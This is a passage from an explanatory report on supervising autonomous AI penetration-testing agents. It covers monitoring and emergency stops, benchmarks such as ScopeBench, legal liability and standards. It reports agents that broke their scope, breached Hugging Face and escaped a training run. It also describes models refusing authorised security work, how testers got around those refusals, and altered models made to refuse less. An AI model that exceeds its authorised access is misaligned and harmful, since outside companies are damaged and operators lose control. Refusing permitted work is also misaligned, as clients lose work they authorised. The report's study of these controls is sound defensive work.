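The operator also needs to search the clinics' systems for accounts, uploaded files and programs that the agents left behind, using the log to work out where to look. If the agents used outside services, the operator needs help from the companies that run them, as AISI did from GitHub. An abrupt stop may leave a change half finished, so the operator should ask the clinics' engineer to check that the booking site still works.

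### OpenAI's new monitoring

Before the breach, OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions focused mainly on its own staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI has since expanded that monitoring across the training and evaluation of its frontier models. It uses other models to check for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch.

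OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, the full hour would have ended at 13:03, 100 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

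The second target is the more important change because it would require responders to stop a run unless they can prove the alert is false. On 27 June, they needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and on tools to halt every run of a given type across the company.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's retrospective estimate, and it comes without a false-alarm rate for the same monitors. Too many false alarms would bring back the problem of the tired reviewer. Even if the estimate is right, a day's warning helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had two weeks' warning in June.

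A penetration-testing operator can copy the deadlines more easily than the monitoring. An operator that rents a model may not see all of its reasoning, and an agent will constantly write about stealing passwords and getting past defences even when it is doing its assigned job. Monitors should therefore concentrate on signs that the agents have left the scope of the test, such as a new destination or an attempt to reach the log server.

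### Telling the test from a real attack

The client's defenders will see much of the same activity from outside. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises them to watch for machine identities that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human", and Kaspersky recommends investigating when hundreds of logins fail across several systems within ten minutes. Authorised agents could repeatedly trigger alerts for both.

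Before the test, the operator should give the defenders its network addresses, the testing hours, the names of the test accounts and a staffed telephone number. The defenders should label alerts that match these details but leave them switched on, because a criminal may attack during the test and a hijacked agent would attack from the operator's own addresses.

When the defenders see suspicious activity, they can ask the operator to check it against the operator's log. If the log has no matching action, the defenders should treat the activity as a real attack, and the operator should pause the test so that the defenders have only one intruder to follow. If the log shows that an agent acted outside the scope, the operator should use the emergency stop. Both sides need to keep their clocks synchronised, or matching thousands of requests will be slow.

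OpenAI and Hugging Face had no such arrangement, since neither expected OpenAI's agents to be in Hugging Face's systems. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned the two incidents were the same only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and was told it already had. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own evidence.

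In a red-team exercise, most defenders can't know about the test beforehand, but a few people at the client should have the schedule and the telephone number. They can then step in before the defenders shut down a healthy service or call the police, and tell the operator to stop if a real attack begins.

Defenders who plan to investigate attacks with AI should test it before an incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open model on its own hardware, and the model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Running it locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the logs weren't sent to another company.

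## What does strict control cost in speed and coverage?

Approval gates, network rules and data limits sometimes block actions that would have revealed a weakness. Agents find more when they can explore, combine small weaknesses into larger ones and act quickly, but each of these freedoms also increases the harm they can do. An agent that explores the dental clinics' network may find the forgotten copy of the staff portal, or it may stray into the payment company's systems. An agent that combines weaknesses can show that a minor flaw in the portal leads to the patient database, but it then has access to patient data. Fast agents can test all three systems in one night, but they can also lock out the reception staff before anyone notices.

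The client loses something from a control only when it blocks work the client has authorised. Blocking attacks on the payment service loses nothing, because the clinics can't authorise them. But if agents are forbidden to change appointments, nobody may be able to prove that one patient can cancel another's.

### Sophos's test on its own network

The security company Sophos tried to test quickly without causing harm. McKerchar's *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here’s what it found* describes how the company's red team gave the agent OpenClaw standard attack tools and access to an old office network. Claw Times dates the post to 9 April 2026. The network was in live use, but most of the company's critical systems were elsewhere. The team expected the network's traffic to be easier to control than a cloud system's. They also hadn't tested the network for a while, so the agent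 had a good chance of finding something.

The team was most worried about an agent that could read untrusted content, open sensitive data and send that data out. A penetration test needs the first two abilities, so the team used strict network controls to limit what data could leave. The team also wrote all the agent's skills itself, based on its existing procedures, and included a light approval step.

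Mapping Active Directory, the service that manages accounts and permissions on a Windows network, took three hours instead of three days. The test produced 23 findings across 11 attack paths, according to SecuritySenses' *We Gave OpenClaw Red Team Tools (It Found Domain Admin)* (2026). McKerchar reports that the agent stayed within its boundaries throughout. When one promising path was blocked, it suggested renting a powerful cloud machine to crack a scrambled password, and did so after a person agreed. A flat ban on new machines would have ended that line of attack.

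The three-day figure covers only one phase of a test. If a working day is eight hours, the agent saved 21 hours, which would shorten a two-week test by about a quarter if everything else took as long as before. Sophos's team also spent most of its time building the guardrails, and McKerchar doesn't say how long that took. Later tests can reuse the guardrails, so most of that work is done for the first test.

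The test shows that an agent can do useful work on a live network under strict controls. A single test is too little to estimate how often such an agent would go wrong, since one that strays in half of its tests would still pass a single test half the time. Sophos didn't run a second agent with looser controls, so nobody knows how many findings the controls prevented. Sophos also sells security products, chose a network where it expected success and judged the results itself. But it published the agent's main instructions, skills and findings, so other teams can try the same design.

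### Waiting and staff time

Supervision can cancel out the savings from using agents. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI systems attack a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. One version of ARTEMIS, a group of agents the researchers built, came second overall, with nine valid findings out of 11. It cost $59 an hour in model fees, about the same as the $60 they give for a professional. A cheaper version cost $18 an hour, but only six of its 11 findings were valid.

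No agent left the scope, but a researcher watched every session and could end it at any time, while one of the university's IT staff watched the network. ARTEMIS's hourly costs don't include these people's time. If an operator paid one watcher $60 an hour, the cheaper version would cost $78 an hour, more than a human tester working alone. If that watcher could safely watch four sessions at once, the cost would fall to $33 an hour per session.

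Checking the findings also takes time. The vendor Pentest-Tools.com surveyed 158 security practitioners, and 87.8% of those who use AI-generated findings said the findings need significant manual validation (*We brought AI Pentests to DEF CON. Here's what practitioners actually said*). Strict control isn't really the cause, because an agent with no restrictions would make false claims too.

The time lost waiting for approval depends on how often agents ask for it. HackerSec's *Yaga Containment Architecture*, a vendor's account of its own product, reports that agents referred 847 of 66,847 actions (1.27%) to a person. At that rate, a night with 10,000 actions would produce about 127 requests, and a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need more than four hours.

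A group of agents can do other work while one request waits for approval, so a slow reviewer doesn't have to hold up the whole test. The delay matters more when an attack has several steps that must happen in order. If four steps each wait 15 minutes for approval, the attack takes an hour longer, and the agent's login may expire before it can continue.

### Weaknesses that agents may not prove

Some weaknesses only show up when a tester does something that a cautious operator would forbid. For example, two patients might be able to book the same appointment if their requests arrive at the same instant, but an agent can't prove this without creating bookings. It also can't find out how much traffic would crash the booking site without risking a crash.

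Testers also have a professional incentive to go further than the client needs. Lin and colleagues gave each finding points for how hard it was to detect and to exploit. A weakness worth five points on each measure earned ten if the tester exploited it, but four if the tester only confirmed that the conditions for it existed. They wanted to reward technical skill, which is reasonable in a study comparing testers. But an operator that chose its agents by this score would favour those that exploit weaknesses over those that only confirm them. Dos Santos proposes scoring demonstrated and potential harm separately, which would reduce this pressure.

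### When models refuse to help

Safety training meant to stop models from helping criminals can also stop them from helping authorised testers. McKerchar says the models regularly refused to cooperate, which slowed the work, although his team could usually get around the refusals.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refused 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, and 43.8% of those asking for help with making a system more secure. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation, the refusal rate for the same requests fell to 13.7%, perhaps because attackers often make such claims too. But the models dated from 2024, and the students were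 asking single questions, not running agents.

Tests closer to agents' work found far fewer refusals. *PentestEval* (2025) recorded six in 648 attempts to write or revise an exploit, or 0.93%. In 400 runs with four models, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found no refusal that persisted after the software restated once that the test was authorised. The researchers withdrew an earlier draft's figure of a 42% refusal rate for Claude after finding that they had mistaken failures of Anthropic's service for refusals.

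The software around a model can also affect whether it refuses. In Lin and colleagues' study, Claude Code and MAPTA refused the test outright, but ARTEMIS, which used the same underlying models, did not. Refusals are therefore an unreliable way to limit a test, since a change of wording may remove them.

An operator might instead choose a model that someone has altered to refuse less. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four standard models with altered versions on 30 vulnerability-analysis tasks. The alterations raised the success rate of the larger of two Google Gemma 4 models from 0.7% to 14.0%, and that of the smaller one from zero to 10.7%. But a Qwen model's success rate fell from 5.3% to 2.0%, and the altered Llama model couldn't use the tools properly.

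The gains probably didn't come from fewer refusals. David and Gervais recorded no refusals in the larger Gemma's runs, and both altered Gemma models also did better at ordinary coding. None of the models solved the hardest tasks, which involved proving that a vulnerability could be triggered or that a patch had fixed it. An operator that switches to an altered model therefore gives up one layer of protection and may not find any more weaknesses.

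### Benchmarks that measure harm as well as findings

A model can get a perfect safety score by doing nothing, so a useful benchmark has to measure findings and harm together. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 24 of 40 core benchmarks report only safety. Of the nine that deal mainly with groups of agents, only two combine safety with usefulness in their measurements.

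In a small student project at Stanford, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho gave four models 30 minutes each to attack two simulated targets, a business website and a water-treatment plant. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the target still worked and, at the plant, whether chemical levels were safe. The risk score falls from a maximum of 1 as an agent exposes private data, views credentials or makes unsafe changes to the plant, so a higher score means safer behavior.

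| Model | Target | Known weaknesses found | Working checks passed | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Website | 8 of 11 | 100% | 0.0002 |
| Claude Haiku | Website | 7 of 11 | 65.5% | 0.0008 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Website | 0 of 11 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | Website | 1 of 11 | 100% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Water plant | 2 of 10 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku | Water plant | 8 of 10 | 17.1% | 0.61 |
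| Gemini Flash Lite | Water plant | 1 of 10 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | Water plant | 1 of 10 | 100% | 0.69 |

The agents that found the most weaknesses usually did the most harm. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini exposed private records 21,619 times and Claude Haiku 4,659 times, counting repeated views of the same record. But GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found one more weakness than Claude Haiku without interrupting the site, so agents don't have to disrupt a site to find its weaknesses. A limit on how many records an agent may open would probably also have prevented most of the exposure.

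Ho ran each combination only once, used small models because of the cost, and chose the weights for each kind of harm by hand. The risk score also has an unexplained flaw. Runs with no listed harm score 0.69 instead of 1. Ho presents the project as a trial of the method and warns against using it to rank models.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, measures whether agents will break the rules to succeed. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, wrote 30 tasks in which the agent can only get the flag by leaving its scope. They ran each task first without a scope, to measure ability, and then with one. If the agent submitted the flag in the second version, it must have broken the rules. A second model checked the remaining runs for violations that didn't produce a flag.

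Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81.1% of the unrestricted tasks and kept to the scope in 70.0% of the restricted runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved fewer tasks (71.1%) and kept to the scope less often (34.4%), so an operator doesn't have to accept more violations to get a more capable model. The two weakest models kept to the scope more often than either, at 75.6% and 86.7%, but they solved only 12.2% of the unrestricted tasks and may not have been able to get far enough to break the rules.

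Of the 558 violations that Caldwell and colleagues counted, 331 produced no submitted flag, so a benchmark that checked only for success would have missed most of them. The second model reports violations in too many runs. An expert who reviewed 50 of its reports agreed with 36. Formal rules of engagement worked no better overall than a casual message with the same limits.

The benchmark can't measure how many legitimate findings agents miss by being cautious, because none of its tasks has a legitimate solution. The lack of one also puts the agents under more pressure than most real tests would. Caldwell and colleagues suggest keeping the model fixed and changing the controls around it, which would show an operator how much each control reduces speed and coverage, but they tested only one set-up.

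### A copy or the live system

Suppose an agent finds that the clinics' booking site accepts dangerous file uploads, and the clinics want to know whether an intruder could use this to reach the patient database. The operator could investigate in three settings.

| Setting | What the agents can find | What they can break | Supervision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy with invented patients | The whole attack, including whether an intruder could delete records or crash the site, but not weaknesses missing from the copy | The copy | A person checks the isolation beforehand, and software stops the test if an agent gets out |
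| Live system, proof of access only | Real settings, forgotten machines and the first step of the attack | The site's speed, staff accounts and the privacy of a few records | Limits on traffic and data, approval for risky steps and a tester on call |
| Live system, full exploitation | How far an intruder could really get, and whether the clinics' defenders respond | Patient records, appointments and connected companies' systems | A tester watching throughout, the clinics' engineer on hand and backups that the clinics have tried restoring |

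A copy leaves out whatever its builders don't know about. The clinics wouldn't have copied the old staff portal, because they had forgotten it was running. Lin and colleagues give a similar example from the university, where ARTEMIS exploited an old server-management page whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers couldn't open it. None of the professionals found that weakness, and few organisations would think to recreate such a page in a copy. Caldwell and colleagues add that it is often impossible to reproduce a client's systems at all.

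If the agent were allowed only to prove access, it could upload a harmless file that prints the server's name and then stop. HackerSec's product similarly replaces destructive commands with harmless ones and lets an agent extract at most ten records. The harmless file would prove that an intruder can run commands on the server, but not that those commands can reach the patient database.

The operator can fill much of this gap by testing on both the copy and the live site. The agents first try the whole attack on the copy, then repeat only its least harmful step on the live site. If the database's permissions might differ between the two, the clinics' engineer can compare the permission settings without attacking anything. Fully exploiting the live site would then be useful mainly for testing how the defenders respond.

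### Does good containment cost much?

Some vendors argue that containment reduces speed and coverage very little, because an operator that trusts the boundary can give its agents more freedom inside it. HackerSec reports that its product detected 94.0% of known vulnerabilities with all ten of its layers of control and 96.2% with none. Removing only the layer that keeps agents in scope raised detection by 0.2 percentage points, removing the approval step raised it by 1.3, and removing the limit on extracted data made no difference. Removing the protection against planted instructions lowered detection to 91.2%, because hostile targets distracted the agents.

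This fits the idea that controls reduce speed and coverage most when they restrict authorised work, but the figures are weak evidence. HackerSec produced them on its own benchmark, and nobody has audited them. If it tried each configuration on the 600 vulnerabilities in its validation set, the 2.2-point gap is about 13 vulnerabilities, which could partly be chance. HackerSec also reports a false-positive rate of 1.2%, but its own count of 12 false alarms in 600 safe cases comes to 2%. OpenAI's figure, a 100-fold reduction in out-of-scope attacks, doesn't measure how many legitimate weaknesses the agents still found.

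Weak containment can also cost money and delay work. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* says the July breach caused significant engineering costs for OpenAI, delayed its research and diverted staff to safety and security work. The commentary concedes that nobody knows how much preventing the breach would have cost.

Some controls remove the realism that clients pay for. Testing on a copy of the system does this, and so do rules that forbid agents on a live system from doing what an intruder would do. But a network rule that keeps agents away from other companies' systems doesn't make the target any less realistic. Even Lin and colleagues' live test was partly artificial, because the IT staff knew about it and allowed suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The operator's report should list the steps that its controls prevented, so that the client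 doesn't mistake an untested path for a safe one.

The most restrictive position is that agents shouldn't test some systems autonomously. Kaplan (2026), in *Agentic AI Pen Testing*, recommends agents for broad, frequent checks before software goes live, and lists industrial control systems among the areas that need people. He argues mainly that agents lack the skill. His company, Synack, sells testing that combines agents with human researchers.

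Ho's water plant test suggests that skilled agents can also be dangerous. Claude Haiku found eight of the plant's ten weaknesses, but the plant failed 83% of its checks. The three models that kept it running found only one or two weaknesses each. Each model ran only once, so this is weak evidence, but a mistake at a real plant could injure people before anyone could stop the agents, and a backup wouldn't undo the injury. That risk is a good reason to keep autonomous agents off live systems whose failure could hurt someone, but a much weaker reason to keep them off an isolated copy, where a crash harms nobody and shows the owner what to fix.

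## What do law, contracts and standards require?

Breaking into the dental clinics' booking site without their permission is usually a crime under US and UK law, even with good motives. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information from it. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to access a program or data, knowing the access is unauthorised.

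The rules of engagement don't always determine what counts as unauthorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing access they have. The court left open whether a contract can put something off limits or whether the computer has to block it. Suppose the clinics give an agent a receptionist's account that can open every patient's record, but the rules of engagement forbid opening real ones. Opening one would break the contract, but US courts might disagree about whether it would also exceed authorised access.

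### When an agent strays without its operator's knowledge

Suppose an agent testing the booking site breaks into the payment company, although its instructions excluded that company and nobody at the operator noticed. No court can convict the agent, because it isn't a legal person. Prosecutors would have to prove that the operator or its staff intended the break-in. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts expect an extremely high burden of proof in the cases involving OpenAI and other developers, because there is no evidence that the developers designed their models to hack into other networks. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

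Carelessness is generally not enough for these offences. The UK Act has a separate offence that covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but prosecutors must still prove that the accused knew the act was unauthorised. That would be hard to prove against an operator that didn't know about the act.

If an operator sees an alert that its agents are inside the payment company's systems and lets them finish, a prosecutor has much better evidence of intent than if it had not known. The case is harder if the operator knows from its own tests that its agents leave the scope in one run in 12, then starts 500 runs with no network controls. It may not want any break-ins, but it should expect about 40. Criminal courts sometimes treat a result as intended if the accused knew it was practically certain. It is unsettled whether they would apply this to an agent's choices.

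Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), avoids the problem by treating agents as tools. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, he said that nobody would ask what to do about a tool that did what someone told it to do. This reasoning works well when the operator ordered the attack, but it is less helpful when the agent attacked a target the operator had told it to avoid.

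*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about whether to rely on the existing hacking law, the FTC's powers or a new federal law. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) says that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the hacking law to "AI agent operators", but this report comes from a small news site and is unconfirmed.

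### Who pays for the damage

A civil claim is more likely to succeed than a prosecution, because a victim suing for negligence doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to break in. The victim has to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the damage. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that the questions will be what the developers knew and what guardrails they had. He compared the developers to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage. Many legal systems hold a tiger's owner liable even if the cage was locked, so the comparison may be harsher than he intended.

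Gallagher, Manson and Robertson of Bloomberg quote Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, as saying he had no word for the summer's incidents other than negligence. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the NCSC, told them that a mainstream security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and regulatory action. These opinions are not court rulings, but courts often consult experts about what reasonable care requires. Operators will also find it increasingly hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing*, a guide by XBOW, which sells AI testing, cites an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance study that found AI agents had exceeded their intended permissions at least occasionally in 53% of organisations.

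Courts in the US and England often reject negligence claims when the loss is purely financial, so the payment company might struggle to recover the cost of investigating a break-in that damaged nothing. The US hacking law lets victims sue for such costs, usually if they reach $5,000 within a year. But somebody must have violated the law, and the basic offence requires intent. The law also bars claims for negligent software design, which gives model developers some protection.

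The contract largely decides whether the clinics or the operator pays for losses. XBOW recommends indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) for out-of-scope activity, harm to third parties, exposed data and failed safety controls. The operator will want an indemnity from the clinics in case they mistakenly list the payment company's address as their own, and the clinics will want one from the operator in case the agents ignore a correct list.

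A contract doesn't limit the rights of people who never signed it. Suppose the contract caps the operator's liability at £10,000, and an agent takes the payment company offline at a cost of £300,000. The cap binds the clinics, but the payment company could still claim the full amount from the operator. A small operator might be unable to pay, so the Cloud Security Alliance, in its January guidance, wants the vendor's insurance to cover the AI's autonomous actions explicitly. It may be unclear whether a policy written for human testers covers them.

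### Systems the client can't authorise

Under the UK Act, consent must come from someone entitled to control the access in question. The clinics can therefore authorise an attack on their own application, but not on the hosting company's management systems or the payment service. Large cloud companies generally let customers test their own rented machines within published rules, which typically forbid flooding a service with traffic. XBOW notes that these policies vary, so the operator should list every outside service the agents could reach and confirm permission before the test begins.

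The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)*, published on 4 November 2026, requires the operator to declare formally who authorised the test, on what legal basis, and whether each cloud host or supplier has agreed and on what conditions. Testing infrastructure without a required permission is out of scope, however valuable the finding. The operator must also arrange in advance how it will report weaknesses that its agents come across in other people's systems.

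### When the agents read personal records

European and UK data-protection law would make the clinics "controllers" of their patients' records, because they decide why and how to use them. The operator is normally a "processor", which may handle the records only on the clinics' instructions and under a written contract. If the agents send the records to an outside model, the model's provider usually becomes a further processor, and the operator needs the clinics' permission to use that provider. An operator that keeps the records to train its own model goes beyond the clinics' instructions and takes on a controller's responsibilities for that use.

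An agent causes a data breach if it posts a patient's row on a public support site, but not necessarily if it only reads the row as part of the agreed test. After a breach, the operator has to tell the clinics without undue delay. The clinics have 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Health records get extra legal protection, so the clinics have a strong legal reason to supply invented patient records for the test.

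To meet these duties, the clinics need to know where the data goes. The November standard requires the operator to name every destination, including the model provider's servers, and to state the country, retention policy and redaction applied for each. It also requires passwords and personal details to be redacted from the agents' activity log as each entry is recorded.

### Rules for human testers

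Most rules for human testers rely on the tester to recognise an unexpected situation and stop. NIST's 2008 guide doesn't require software to enforce the scope, because it assumes that testers will understand the limits they read.

The financial industry's rules are stricter because the tests take place on live systems. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* describes tests that imitate attackers trying to compromise a firm's important business services. European central banks have a similar framework, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms that regulators select to undergo such tests, generally at least once every three years. The regulator validates the scope, and a small control team inside the firm manages the test in secret and can suspend it.

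DORA also covers two matters that contracts for AI testing often leave open. If a test includes an outside technology supplier, the financial firm must secure that supplier's participation. External testers must carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. Both rules would suit autonomous testing, although an insurer might not class an agent's unprompted attack as either misconduct or negligence.

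### Guidance for autonomous tests

Several organisations published guidance for autonomous tests in 2026, and vendors of such tests helped write much of it. OWASP, a non-profit known for its work on software security, published the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), but the vendor Astra Security says in *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026* (2026) that it co-leads the project. All four lead authors and contributors named in the Cloud Security Alliance's November standard work at the vendor Terra Security. The Alliance's January guidance names no author and quotes a former tester for Synack, another vendor. The guides by XBOW and by Shah of Aikido are openly vendor publications.

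The table compares these documents with the rules for human testers.

| Document | Who wrote it | Scope | Emergency stop | Log | Data | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guide (2008) | US government | Written rules | Criteria for halting | Testers' activity log | Handling plan | Not required |
| DORA and its detailed rules | EU lawmakers and regulators | Validated by the regulator | Control team can suspend | Testers' report on the attacks | Independent assurance that testers protect it | Required |
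| Cloud Security Alliance, January | No named author | Network filters | Real-time stop button | Complete and unalterable | Masking and a retention policy | Must cover autonomous actions |
| Cloud Security Alliance, November | Terra Security staff | Declared, with runtime enforcement for the riskiest tests | Outside the agents' control, with a time limit | Tamper-evident for higher-level claims | Declared destinations, redaction and deletion | Disclosed for the highest level of reliance |
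| OWASP | Community project, co-led by a vendor | 26 requirements | Kill switches | Audit trail | Rules for AI providers and for separating clients | Not one of its eight subjects |
| XBOW | Vendor | Enforced by technical controls | Stop controls | Every attempt, with reasons | Masking, retention and deletion | Indemnities only |
| Shah | Vendor | Every request checked | Immediate halt | Every action open to inspection | Guarantees about where it is stored | Not mentioned |

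All seven documents cover scope, stopping and data in some form. The main change from the older rules is that, under the documents on autonomous testing, software should enforce the scope. The incidents of 2026 suggest that this is necessary. The insurance column is the least consistent. Vendors have an obvious reason to write more about controls they can sell than about losses they might have to cover, though technical authors may leave insurance to the lawyers.

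### Requirements that a client can check

The clinics can test some of these requirements before they sign. They can ask the operator to point an agent at an excluded address that the clinics control, then check whether any traffic arrives. They can press the emergency stop and time how long the agents take to halt. They can also ask the operator to try changing a log entry from an agent's account.

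The November standard has unusually demanding requirements for stopping the agents. An independent evaluator has to test the stop control from the authorised person's command to its effect on the agents, not just confirm that it exists. If monitoring or the stop channel fails, the agents have to suspend their attacks until it is restored. After the test, the operator has to account for every login, tunnel or other means of access that the agents created.

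For higher-level claims, the evaluator must also attack the agents with methods such as planted instructions and poisoned memory. It must then compare how they behave when they know they are being evaluated and when they don't. GPT-6 Astra's suspicions in AISI's simulation show why this comparison is useful. Changing the model invalidates the affected certifications until the evaluator rechecks the system, which could become expensive for an operator that upgrades every few months.

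Nobody can get this certification yet, because the companion documents that evaluators need don't exist. Once they do, the certificate will mainly show how far a client can trust a test's results. The Cloud Security Alliance forbids anyone to present the certificate as proof that a system is safe to deploy.

The OWASP standard focuses more directly on safe operation. Its lowest tier has 72 requirements, which are meant to keep a platform inside its scope, let people stop it immediately and preserve an audit trail. The middle tier adds 85 requirements, and the highest tier, for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous systems, adds another 16. But OWASP has no certification body and accepts self-assessment, so a vendor that claims to conform may be relying only on its own assessment. A client should read the evidence and ask who did the assessment.

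CREST's scheme involves an outside assessor. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that CREST added an optional AI module to its accreditation for testing companies on 28 July. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ten companies had it by early September. The accreditation covers AI-enabled testing generally, most of which is still not autonomous. In CREST's research, 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for scanning, but only 9% used autonomous agents. CREST also invites companies to sign a charter on responsible AI, but a client learns less from this public promise than from an assessment.

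Even a careful operator can only promise to meet other requirements. The clinics can't inspect a model provider's servers to confirm that it deleted a patient's record or kept it out of training. Shah says people can verify, enforce or audit each of Aikido's requirements. That seems right for blocked addresses and stop buttons, but less so for guarantees about where data goes after it leaves. For those guarantees, the clinics have to rely on the contract, outside audits of the provider and the right to sue.

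### Official reactions since the summer

The FTC opened its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, according to The Indian Express. It is examining whether AI companies have broken the laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which don't require proof that a company intended to hack anyone. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers past incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests hack outsiders and cause harm. If the FTC adopts that position, penetration-testing operators could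 face liability too, because they routinely give agents such instructions.

The White House has asked for reports of incidents but hasn't proposed new laws. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a US government website. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies that reporting and fixing such incidents was mandatory. In *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, Aydogan (2026) notes that the force's statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement. It's also unclear whether a security firm that rents a model counts as an AI company.

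The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at its first official meeting the task force commissioned a study of AI risks, including how to control models and hold someone accountable for them, but didn't discuss any new rules. The task force is also building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches.

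On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 of them public. Such a loss of control doesn't always involve a successful attack. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

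The complaint also says that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to blame the whole episode on a model acting without its knowledge.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, but it could count violations differently. That sum would be trivial for OpenAI. The state is also asking for an injunction, which could restrict how OpenAI tests its agents in future and would probably matter far more to it than the penalties.
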